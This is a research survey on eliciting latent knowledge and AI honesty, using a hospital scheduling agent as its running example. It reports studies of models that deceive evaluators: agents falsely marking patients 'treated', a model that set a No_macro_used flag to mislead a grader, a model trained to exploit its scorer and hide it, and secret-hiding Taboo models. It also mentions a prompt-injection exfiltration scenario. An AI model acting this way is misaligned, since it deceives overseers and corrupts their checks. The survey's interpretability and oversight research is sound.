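Theorem 5.1 shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the most reward in that training is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations make one answer the most likely to be true and a different answer the most likely to get the reward. For example, if a nurse believes every "treated" flag and the agent can also see that the pump never ran, the agent can predict the nurse's mistake. A nurse who ticks the wrong box on 2% of forms at random doesn't make learnable mistakes, because the true answer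 is still the best guess about what the nurse will tick. Training a more capable agent makes the problem worse, because a less capable one might not notice the pattern in the mistakes.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In the paper's example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. The agent could learn to predict whether code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. These policies agree on all the training code. They differ on code in which somebody has hidden a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The proof generalises the example:

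1. Consider one goal that rewards the true answer and another that rewards the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
2. Take an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. During training, it also does as well as possible on the first.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, so it may produce this one.
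4. Outside training, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and the agent then gives the wrong answer even though it knows the right one.

The argument depends most on its third step. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. But a strategy can be more likely to produce one of them for reasons other than reward, such as the design of the network, what the model learned earlier, or a penalty like the ones ARC considered. The theorem also doesn't show how likely training is to produce an evaluation simulator. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, which is that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. The result doesn't rule out methods that read a model's internals.

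Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions exclude ontology mismatch. In one way that makes the result more worrying, because honesty isn't guaranteed even when there is nothing to translate. But the theorems also don't cover the case in which most of ARC's strategies failed. If the hospital's agent has no variable for infusions, P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) is undefined and the agent has no honest answer to give. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that ontology mismatch may make ELK difficult even to define.

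Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything that determines its reward, which would often be false in a hospital. If the agent reports that patient 208 will miss the infusion and a nurse steps in, the answer has changed whether the patient gets the infusion.

### Attempts to break the tie

Training might favour honesty without special effort if a language model already distinguishes true statements from false ones more easily than it distinguishes statements people would accept from those they wouldn't. Some methods rely on this by training on easy questions, as in the original SmartVault proposal. Others start without labels. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, which puts something like ARC's consistency checks into practice.

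The method works only if the concept already stands out to the model. The researchers tested it on pairs of poems where the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they didn't tell the model about this preference. The method did no better than random guessing. They designed the task to be impossible, but a hospital has preferences like this too. If a ward counts an infusion as late after 20 minutes, the model can't discover that by making its answers consistent.

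Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both kinds of method under less favourable conditions. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, and performance fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. This is a milder version of the human simulator problem, in that a method that finds the most prominent distinction may find the wrong one.

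Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the training examples were true or safe, and mixed maths problems with political claims that have no objective answer. No method reliably handled any of the three difficulties, and combining methods helped only partly. The hospital would face all three. Its records reflect what staff believe, nearly every example would be a "yes" because most infusions go ahead, and some questions have no clear answer. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. These are well behind the best current models, so the exact results may not carry over.

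Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead attach a description of the evaluator to every training example, so the model learns how the rewarded answer depends on who is judging. People using the model then give it a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. A hospital could label its examples "judged from the dashboard", "judged from the pump's log" and "judged at the bedside", then ask for answers that would satisfy somebody who had seen everything.

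In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four political standpoints, two progressive and two conservative. They trained one version with the correct label for each article, one with no labels, and one with shuffled labels. They then asked for "unbiased" articles, a label that never appeared in training, and had another model grade 1,350 pairs of responses. In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model evaluated whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and the label described how easily the user could sway the evaluator.

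| Result | Correct labels | No labels | Shuffled labels | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed responses | 64.8% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 82.0% |
| Wrong sums that the model accepted | 21.6% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 47.4% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the benefit came from what the labels meant, not the extra text. But the biased articles had done a lot of damage, and correct labels undid a little under half of it. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores. In the arithmetic experiment, Harris and colleagues trained nine copies that differed only in their random starting conditions. Six learned to follow the labels, and the other three kept agreeing with users.

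The reward in the arithmetic experiment also made the task easier than it sounds. When the user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. Accepting a wrong sum therefore earned more only when *s* was above 1. Stricter evaluators, with *s* below 1, already rewarded the honest answer more, and the final test used a label for *s* = 0. The model had to extend a trend it had already seen, which is easier than working out the truth from evaluators who were all fooled.

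Evaluation-conditioned training unexpectedly favors a model that simulates evaluations, and then asks that model to simulate a very good evaluator. If the model interprets this as an evaluator who is never wrong, its answers should be honest. If it interprets this as the most careful person imaginable, it will still miss an attack that exploits an unknown fact about transistors. Both interpretations fit the training data.

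### The Alignment Research Center's later work

ARC no longer concentrates on training reporters. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the centre's shift to what it calls the matching sampling principle, and says that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

The new work is about estimating how often a model will produce a catastrophic output. Let *M* be the model, *x* an input, and *C* a detector that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The frequency of catastrophes is then the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the inputs the model receives. Estimating it by trying random inputs is impractical if catastrophes are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million.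 Finding the overall probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply the results.

According to the matching sampling principle, every neural network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. This matters for honesty because a model might behave well on every input anyone tries. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people, so this part of the plan avoids translating the model's concepts into human ones.

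The detector *C* still has to recognise a bad outcome. If *M* is more capable than *C*, it could produce a catastrophic output that *C* accepts, just as the SmartVault could produce a reassuring video. *Competing with sampling* mostly leaves this problem for other work. Among the ideas at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mechanistic anomaly detection addresses it most directly. It would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reason, such as a fake image in front of the camera. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. The same piece describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda. That question includes the technical problem of distinguishing an action that makes the world better from one that only makes the user think it has.

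Progress on estimation has been more concrete, though mostly on simple networks so far. *Low probability estimation* describes experiments by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and colleagues on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than random sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs. The team then turned to theory and networks with random weights, and now has an algorithm that outperforms sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a common type of network, when averaged over random weights. ARC and the company AIcrowd have also launched a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms.

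Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC's plan rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If both bets succeed, an explanation could show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

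## Whether language models share human categories, and whether these can be read out

ARC's strategies failed mostly in imagined cases where the predictor's concepts were very different from any that people use. The hospital's agent is a language model trained on text that people wrote, so its concepts may already be close to a nurse's. If so, a fairly simple method might find "patient 208 won't get the infusion" in its activations.

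### Why the categories might be shared

When asked whether a patient would mind losing the blood test before an infusion, a current language model will answer yes and explain why, without needing a definition of "mind". It may add something that nobody on the ward has written down, such as that the patient took a day off work.

*Convergence of abstractions* explains how alignment could be easier if the environment largely determines which abstractions a system learns. The system's world model may then come to contain an accurate representation of human values, and engineers could build a relatively simple optimiser that points to it. According to the piece, this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

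Models' internal activations also provide evidence. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks each activation into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and researchers look at which texts activate each feature. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports features in two of Google's Gemma 3 models that respond selectively to particular categories of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that language models represent truth and falsehood linearly, so a direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones.

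### Electrons, actions and effort

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to have concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks that if he changed his own view on this one point and followed through the consequences, he would end up with roughly Yudkowsky's picture of AI.

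Yudkowsky replies that he expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do, and much less in concepts that involve facts about the AI itself. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort.

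The hospital's agent needs all of these. Whether a blood count is low is a matter of prediction. "Duplicate" is partly about action, since it marks the rows that somebody can safely cancel. If the staff want a warning that a tired nurse can follow, the agent also needs some idea of what is easy to understand.

Yudkowsky's argument omits one reason to expect language models to share human categories. People constantly write about effort and confusion, so a model that predicts their writing has to represent both. But the model could use these concepts to predict what people write without ever using them to choose its own actions. Further training on tasks could also add concepts that no human text contains.

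*The Grounding Gap* offers some support for both men's views. It repeated two psychology experiments on 21 language models, asking them to list properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people do, and gave more abstract properties instead. Their answers correlated very poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models did no better. Yet when the models rated concepts, they showed a reasonable understanding of the categories, so they had much of the human structure but didn't produce it unprompted.

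### Olives, vehicles and words

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that some members of everyday categories seem more typical than others. An orange, for example, seems a more typical fruit than a squash. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares models with people using one of her datasets, which contains typicality ratings for 552 items in ten categories.

A model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling its training data. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, therefore also asked models questions that hardly anybody has written about, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" They took objects and categories from a classic study by Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, paired the objects with both right and wrong categories, and asked people the same questions.

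The models differed from people in surprising ways. Some classed "words", which was included because Rosch and Mervis had listed it as an unusual kind of weapon, as vehicles or clothing. Models also classed several vegetables as fruit, and things from other categories as weapons. The vegetable answers may partly reflect botany, in which a tomato is a fruit, and English speakers call words a vehicle for ideas. But a person who knows these facts still understands what the question means. Rane and colleagues also show that such errors lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks.

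The hospital could use this method. Its staff would normally test what the agent counts as a duplicate on pairs of bookings that clerks disagree about. They could add pairs that no clerk would think of, such as a birth and a fire drill in the same room, because a strange answer would show that the agent defines duplicates differently than the clerks do.

### Defining a concept and using it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams rely on such links between abilities, which may not hold for models.

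An interpretation of a concept classifies every string as fitting the concept or not. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get them all wrong in the same way. A small set of questions can therefore be a *keystone*, meaning that any human interpretation that answers those questions correctly is correct everywhere. A language model may have an interpretation that no human would have, so it can answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

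"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and collected 3,159 labelled answers. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example to specification, and 40% of the time at editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The published failure rate for judging whether a given example fitted is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1, so about 28% of those answers were wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

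Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a harder test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded those answers along with some deliberately faulty ones. Models graded about 31% of these answers wrongly, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test.

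These models are well behind today's, so the numbers are probably out of date. Mancoridis and colleagues also give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. The harder test counts a mistake in working out who is whose cousin as a failure to understand what a cousin is. The warning about definitions still seems right. Even if the agent defines "duplicate booking" flawlessly, the hospital's staff learn little about which rows it will cancel, so they have to test it on rows.

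A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, either. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured the total probability a model gave to all wordings of the correct answer at the point where it committed to an answer. In a substantial share of wrong answers from instruction-tuned models, the correct concept had a non-trivial probability, and this happened more often in larger models. If the right concept is present even when the model answers wrongly, it may be worth looking for it inside the model.

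### Probes and two early tests

A linear probe is the simplest way to look. It takes an activation *h*, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The hospital could train one on past cases to estimate whether a patient will get an infusion. It has to be simple, because a complicated enough probe could work out the answer itself, much as flexible translations can match any network to any algorithm. And it learns whatever predicts the labels. If the labels came from the pharmacy's records, the probe might find the variable for what the pharmacy typed.

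Fabien Roger and colleagues built tests for this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each of their four text-based datasets includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a model that predicts the measurements well. When every measurement is positive, the task is to determine whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible score. They recommended building better benchmarks, and also training an agent and measuring directly how well it does.

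In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes on the activations could recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, including on problems harder than those used to train the probe. This was encouraging for ELK because it showed a reporter generalizing from easy questions to harder ones. But the fine-tuning taught the model a rule for departing from the right answer, so the model may have had to compute that answer first. If an agent never worked out what row 4417 was for, a probe would have no such answer to recover.

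Researchers still use the quirky models. *MechELK* (2026) has three benchmarks for reading latent knowledge with sparse autoencoders, one of which includes 1,200 factual questions with quirky models. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model instead of using an external reader. This persona can use the model's internal states when it reports on them.

### Activation oracles

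A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a reader that could take any question in plain English. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input. They make one as follows:

1. They run the target model on a text and save its activations, *v*, at one or more tokens.
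2. They give a copy of the same model a prompt that contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this statement true?"
3. At each placeholder, they add the saved activation to the copy's own activation *h*, scaled to the same size: *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.
4. They train the copy to give the right answer, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones it was given, a task that needs no human labels. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one high-end GPU.

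The tests used models fine-tuned to contain something new, although the oracle was trained only on activations from the original model. In the Taboo test, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this game as a small, controlled case of a model that hides information from its operators.

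| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word (Taboo) | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals |
| An instruction hidden in encoded text | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals |
| Facts about invented people, from open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |
| The kind of bad advice a model had learned to give | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for a method that needs tuning for each task |

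With Claude Haiku 3.5, the score for invented people was 35%. The oracle may not be the only cause of the low scores for the open models, because the targets themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often gives wrong answers, and because it wasn't trained to express doubt, it usually answers even when its confidence is low. The hospital couldn't tell from a firm "yes" whether the infusion was certain or the oracle had no basis for its answer.

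### Reading the activations or rereading the text

An oracle could also score well by recovering the target's input from the activations and answering from that. To test whether descriptions of activations contain anything beyond what is in the input, Li and colleagues compared readers that had the activations with a model that had only the input text (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). On some tasks the activations seemed to add nothing.

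The invented people were Li and colleagues' own test for this problem. The prompt contains only a name, so the oracle can't find the person's favourite food by reconstructing the prompt. Earlier oracles did barely better than chance on this test. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists the problem among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes improvements including better conversational data and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task for training without labels.

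Suppose the hospital's oracle reports that cancelling row 4417 will delay an infusion. If the patient's file was in the prompt, a second language model could have read it and predicted the same delay with less work. That may be all the staff need to predict what will happen to the patient. But the second model's prediction can't show whether the agent had represented the delay when it made the call, which is what the staff would need to tell whether the agent knew about the delay and cancelled anyway.

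### An oracle that misses what it was trained on

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tests training an oracle on the model it will inspect. The experiments used Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B, with five secret words. They compared an oracle trained on the original model, oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret as the one under test.

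| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models trained only on the game and taught to give helpful hints. With models that refused to discuss the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

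A linear probe could still detect the secret word inside the oracle that failed to output it, and the suppression grew in the oracle's later layers. One plausible reason is that every training example contained a trace of the word that never helped to answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. A hospital might have the same problem. If its agent had learned to keep the count of overdue infusions low by any means, an oracle trained on that agent could be the least likely to reveal this. An oracle trained on the model as it was before the hospital fine-tuned it would be a better choice, or at least a useful check.

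Training data may partly explain why the 94% is so much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, though the two experiments also used different models and prompts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned their Taboo models on 90% ordinary chat data so that the secret wouldn't be too easy to read. A model trained only on a game about leaves probably has information about leaves throughout its activations. An agent that handles thousands of unrelated bookings is more like the models trained mostly on ordinary chat.

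### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need questions whose answers somebody already has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the target. The *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the *reconstructor* has to recover *h* from the text alone. Training lowers the average squared error:

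L = E[‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²]

The reconstructor, whose output is AR(*z*), learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error. Nobody has to judge whether the text is true, so this reward doesn't favour a verbalizer that copies an evaluator's mistakes, whereas feedback on a reporter's answers could favour a reporter that did.

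The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, though, and in some early runs the activations could be reconstructed well from garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The text accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. To check whether the models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

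Two of the case studies resemble the hospital's problem. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true, much as an agent might type "treated" for an untreated patient. The texts described setting the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's own output contained no such reasoning.

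Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer's texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. They told Opus 4.6 to give an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

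Their largest test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of the model's odd habits without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder had itself been trained starting from the audited model, so the blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found isn't inevitable. But the result depended on the layer, and an autoencoder at a later layer revealed some of the habits but never the reason for them.

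### What the descriptions get wrong

The verbalizer's descriptions regularly include made-up claims. For a passage about the history of a Korean dynasty, a description might name a source that the passage doesn't mention. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also usually hurts the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true. If a description repeatedly mentioned a delayed treatment, it would be worth calling the ward to check, even if the description got the patient's name wrong.

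A concept's absence from the verbalizer's texts is harder to interpret. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the verbalizer's texts often contained no sign of this, even at tokens next to the remark. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to apply it to every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The hospital would have to choose which tokens to check, and the one just before each call to `set_status` would be an obvious choice.

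The method also provides weaker evidence about ontology mismatch than its fluent texts suggest. Its vocabulary comes from summaries written in human terms, so it will describe an activation in those terms whether or not the activation has a human equivalent. At least a fifth of the variance remains unexplained, and that part could include an unfamiliar concept, or a familiar one that comes up so rarely that leaving it out would hardly change the average error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

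### From secret words to missed infusions

Most of this evidence concerns things that researchers planted: a hidden word in the Taboo models, a hidden correct answer in the quirky models and a hidden motive in the audited Haiku. Researchers can grade these tests because they know what they planted, but reading "leaf" from a model trained on that word is very different from learning that a treatment won't happen. The measurement-tampering benchmarks come closest to testing for outcomes, although those outcomes occur only in text. The rigged tool and the false macro flag also involve reports that conflict with events, but each is a single case.

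The hospital could test this more directly by sending nurses to visit a random sample of patients whose records all say "treated". Staff would then compare the nurses' findings with the oracle's or verbalizer's output from before the agent acted. A second language model would get the same records without the activations. If its output matched the nurses' findings equally well, the activations would have added nothing.

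Even a good reader would raise many false alarms, because most records are correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients marked "treated" weren't, and the reader catches 9 of them but also flags 4% of the rest. It flags about 49 patients, 40 of whom were treated. The staff couldn't discipline anyone or retrain an agent based on those flags. But a nurse who visited the 49 flagged patients would find nine who were untreated, compared with probably one or none among 49 chosen at random.

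## Writing down what tool calls do in terms people care about

A hospital that can't rely on reading its agent's activations can still write down what the agent's tools do. The engineers know that `set_status` changes an appointment, and the staff know what happens to a patient whose appointment disappears. They can record this combined knowledge as anything from a few yes-or-no labels to a mathematical model of the whole hospital.

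Such descriptions matter more as agents go from only reading information to also changing things. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), Stein analysed 177,436 public tools and found that those that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. A server provides the tools, and the application that runs the model, called the client, shows the model their descriptions. The protocol's official blog (2026) explains four labels that whoever writes the server can add to each tool. The last column shows what the hospital's engineers might enter for `set_status`.

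| Label | Question | Assumed if missing | `set_status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it do more than add things? | Yes | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | Yes | No |

A client can use the labels to decide when to interrupt, for example by running read-only tools freely and showing a warning before destructive ones. The hospital's four labels accurately describe the tool, but the harm depends on the particular call, and the labels are the same whether row 4417 is a blood test or a true duplicate. If the client warned before every destructive call, a clerk would see a warning for every cancellation and soon stop reading them.

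Even whether a call is "safe to repeat" depends on which effects the engineers count. A second identical call leaves the row unchanged, but if the hospital's software texts the patient after every call, the patient gets two messages.

The client also can't see the code behind a label, so a malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use information it can't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), still requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The blog's advice to developers who need a guarantee is to use network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can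 reach. The risk is lower for the hospital because it runs both the server and the client.

Honest developers also describe their tools wrongly. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a tool as inconsistent if it does something different from what its description says or has an effect the description omits. One example is a weather tool that also saves the user's city to a profile. They used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. Most of these tools came from a small fraction of the servers, and the most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do. But a description of `set_status` could match the code perfectly without mentioning infusions, because the code doesn't mention them either.

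Labels on single tools also can't show what several tools make possible together. The protocol's blog cites a warning from the programmer Simon Willison about agents that can read private data, see text written by strangers and send messages. A stranger could write text instructing such an agent to send out the private data, even if each tool looked harmless on its own.

### Sorting actions by their effects

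Engineers can have a model judge each action in its context instead of labelling the tool, but this requires categories of effect. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop et al., 2024) presents a set for phone apps, developed in workshops with 12 experts. Its 10 general categories and 35 specific ones include effects on other people and whether the user can verify that the action worked.

Reversibility was more complicated than the researchers had expected. Some actions can be undone only within a time limit, as when an app lets users retract a message for two minutes. Others get harder to undo at each stage. For example, an order is harder to cancel once it has shipped, and the hospital's cancellation is in this category too. Undoing an action can also have side effects, such as a confirmation email.

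Participants then recorded 250 tasks in real apps, and annotators rated how much each one mattered. They chose "minimal" if they would let an agent do the task unasked, "moderate" if they would want to confirm it, and "significant" if they would want to do it themselves. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched the annotators' rating 58.37% of the time. Always answering "moderate" would have matched it 49.3% of the time. Today's models are much better, but the study's findings about people may still hold. The first two annotators agreed on the overall rating 95.0% of the time but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The hospital's staff may therefore find it easier to agree on which cancellations they want to see first than on why.

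*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) rates 4,939 actions on 193 websites using a simpler scale. An action is safe if its effects are trivial, low-risk if they are minor, reversible and limited to the user, and high-risk if they are serious, hard to reverse or may affect other people. The leading models tested caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the data raised the share it caught from 20% to 76%. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't help the hospital much, because nearly every cancellation affects somebody other than the clerk who runs the agent and would therefore be rated high-risk, including the useful ones.

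A classifier can do better if it is also given the user's request. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026, *OSGuard*) gave models an instruction, the state of the screen and a proposed action, and had them classify the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best model was right on 79.9% of 324 examples. They then used this model to guard an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks, altered so that an easy shortcut would do damage.

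| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28 | 17 |
| Agent with the best guardrail | 28 | 15 |

The guardrail prevented two unsafe completions, but the number of safe ones didn't rise. One reason may be that most of the unsafe actions in the first test were probably easier to spot than a plausible shortcut, since 88 of the 128 came from a model that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had asked to propose unsafe actions. The guardrails were substantially less accurate on actions from the altered tasks.

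### Contracts, and rules about sequences of calls

A *tool contract* is a written statement of what must be true before a tool is called and what will be true afterwards. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines the contract for a tool *a* as a pair (*P*ₐ, *Q*ₐ), where *P*ₐ is a precondition on the tool's inputs and *Q*ₐ is a postcondition on its inputs and result. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The contract for `set_status` could require that the row exists and the status is valid, and guarantee that the row has the new status afterwards.

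Each contract covers only one call. Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, therefore also has rules about the *trace*, the list of all calls so far with their arguments and results. One rule for an airline's agent is that it must look up a reservation before cancelling it:

∀ *c*₁: Cancel(*x*). ∃ *c*₂: LookUp(*x*′). *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *x* = *x*′

Before any call *c*₁ cancels a reservation, an earlier call *c*₂ must have looked up the same reservation (*c*₂ ≺ *c*₁). Suppose a customer has two reservations, A and B, and wants to cancel only A.

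| What the agent does | Rule | Result for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up A, cancels A | Satisfied | Gets what they wanted |
| Looks up B, cancels A | Broken | Gets what they wanted |
| Looks up A and B, cancels B | Satisfied | Loses the trip they wanted to take |
| Looks up A, then stops | Satisfied | Still has the trip they didn't want |

The rule doesn't cover what the customer wants or require the agent to use what it read. An agent can also satisfy the rule by never canceling anything.

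Another of Soteria's rules is stricter because it depends on the result of a check. The agent may cancel only after checking whether the customer has already taken any of the flights and finding that they haven't. The hospital could likewise allow a cancellation only after a tool has checked whether another appointment requires that row and returned no. This would have protected patient 208 if the hospital had such a tool and its result was correct. In Jackson's scheme, the rule belongs in the specification, and the claim that the tool's results are correct is a domain assumption.

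Soteria applies its rules in three stages:

1. A language model translates the written policy into formulas, which people check and correct. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas.
2. For each task, the agent's model writes a plan with branches. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.
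3. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the plan shows the agent how else it could continue.

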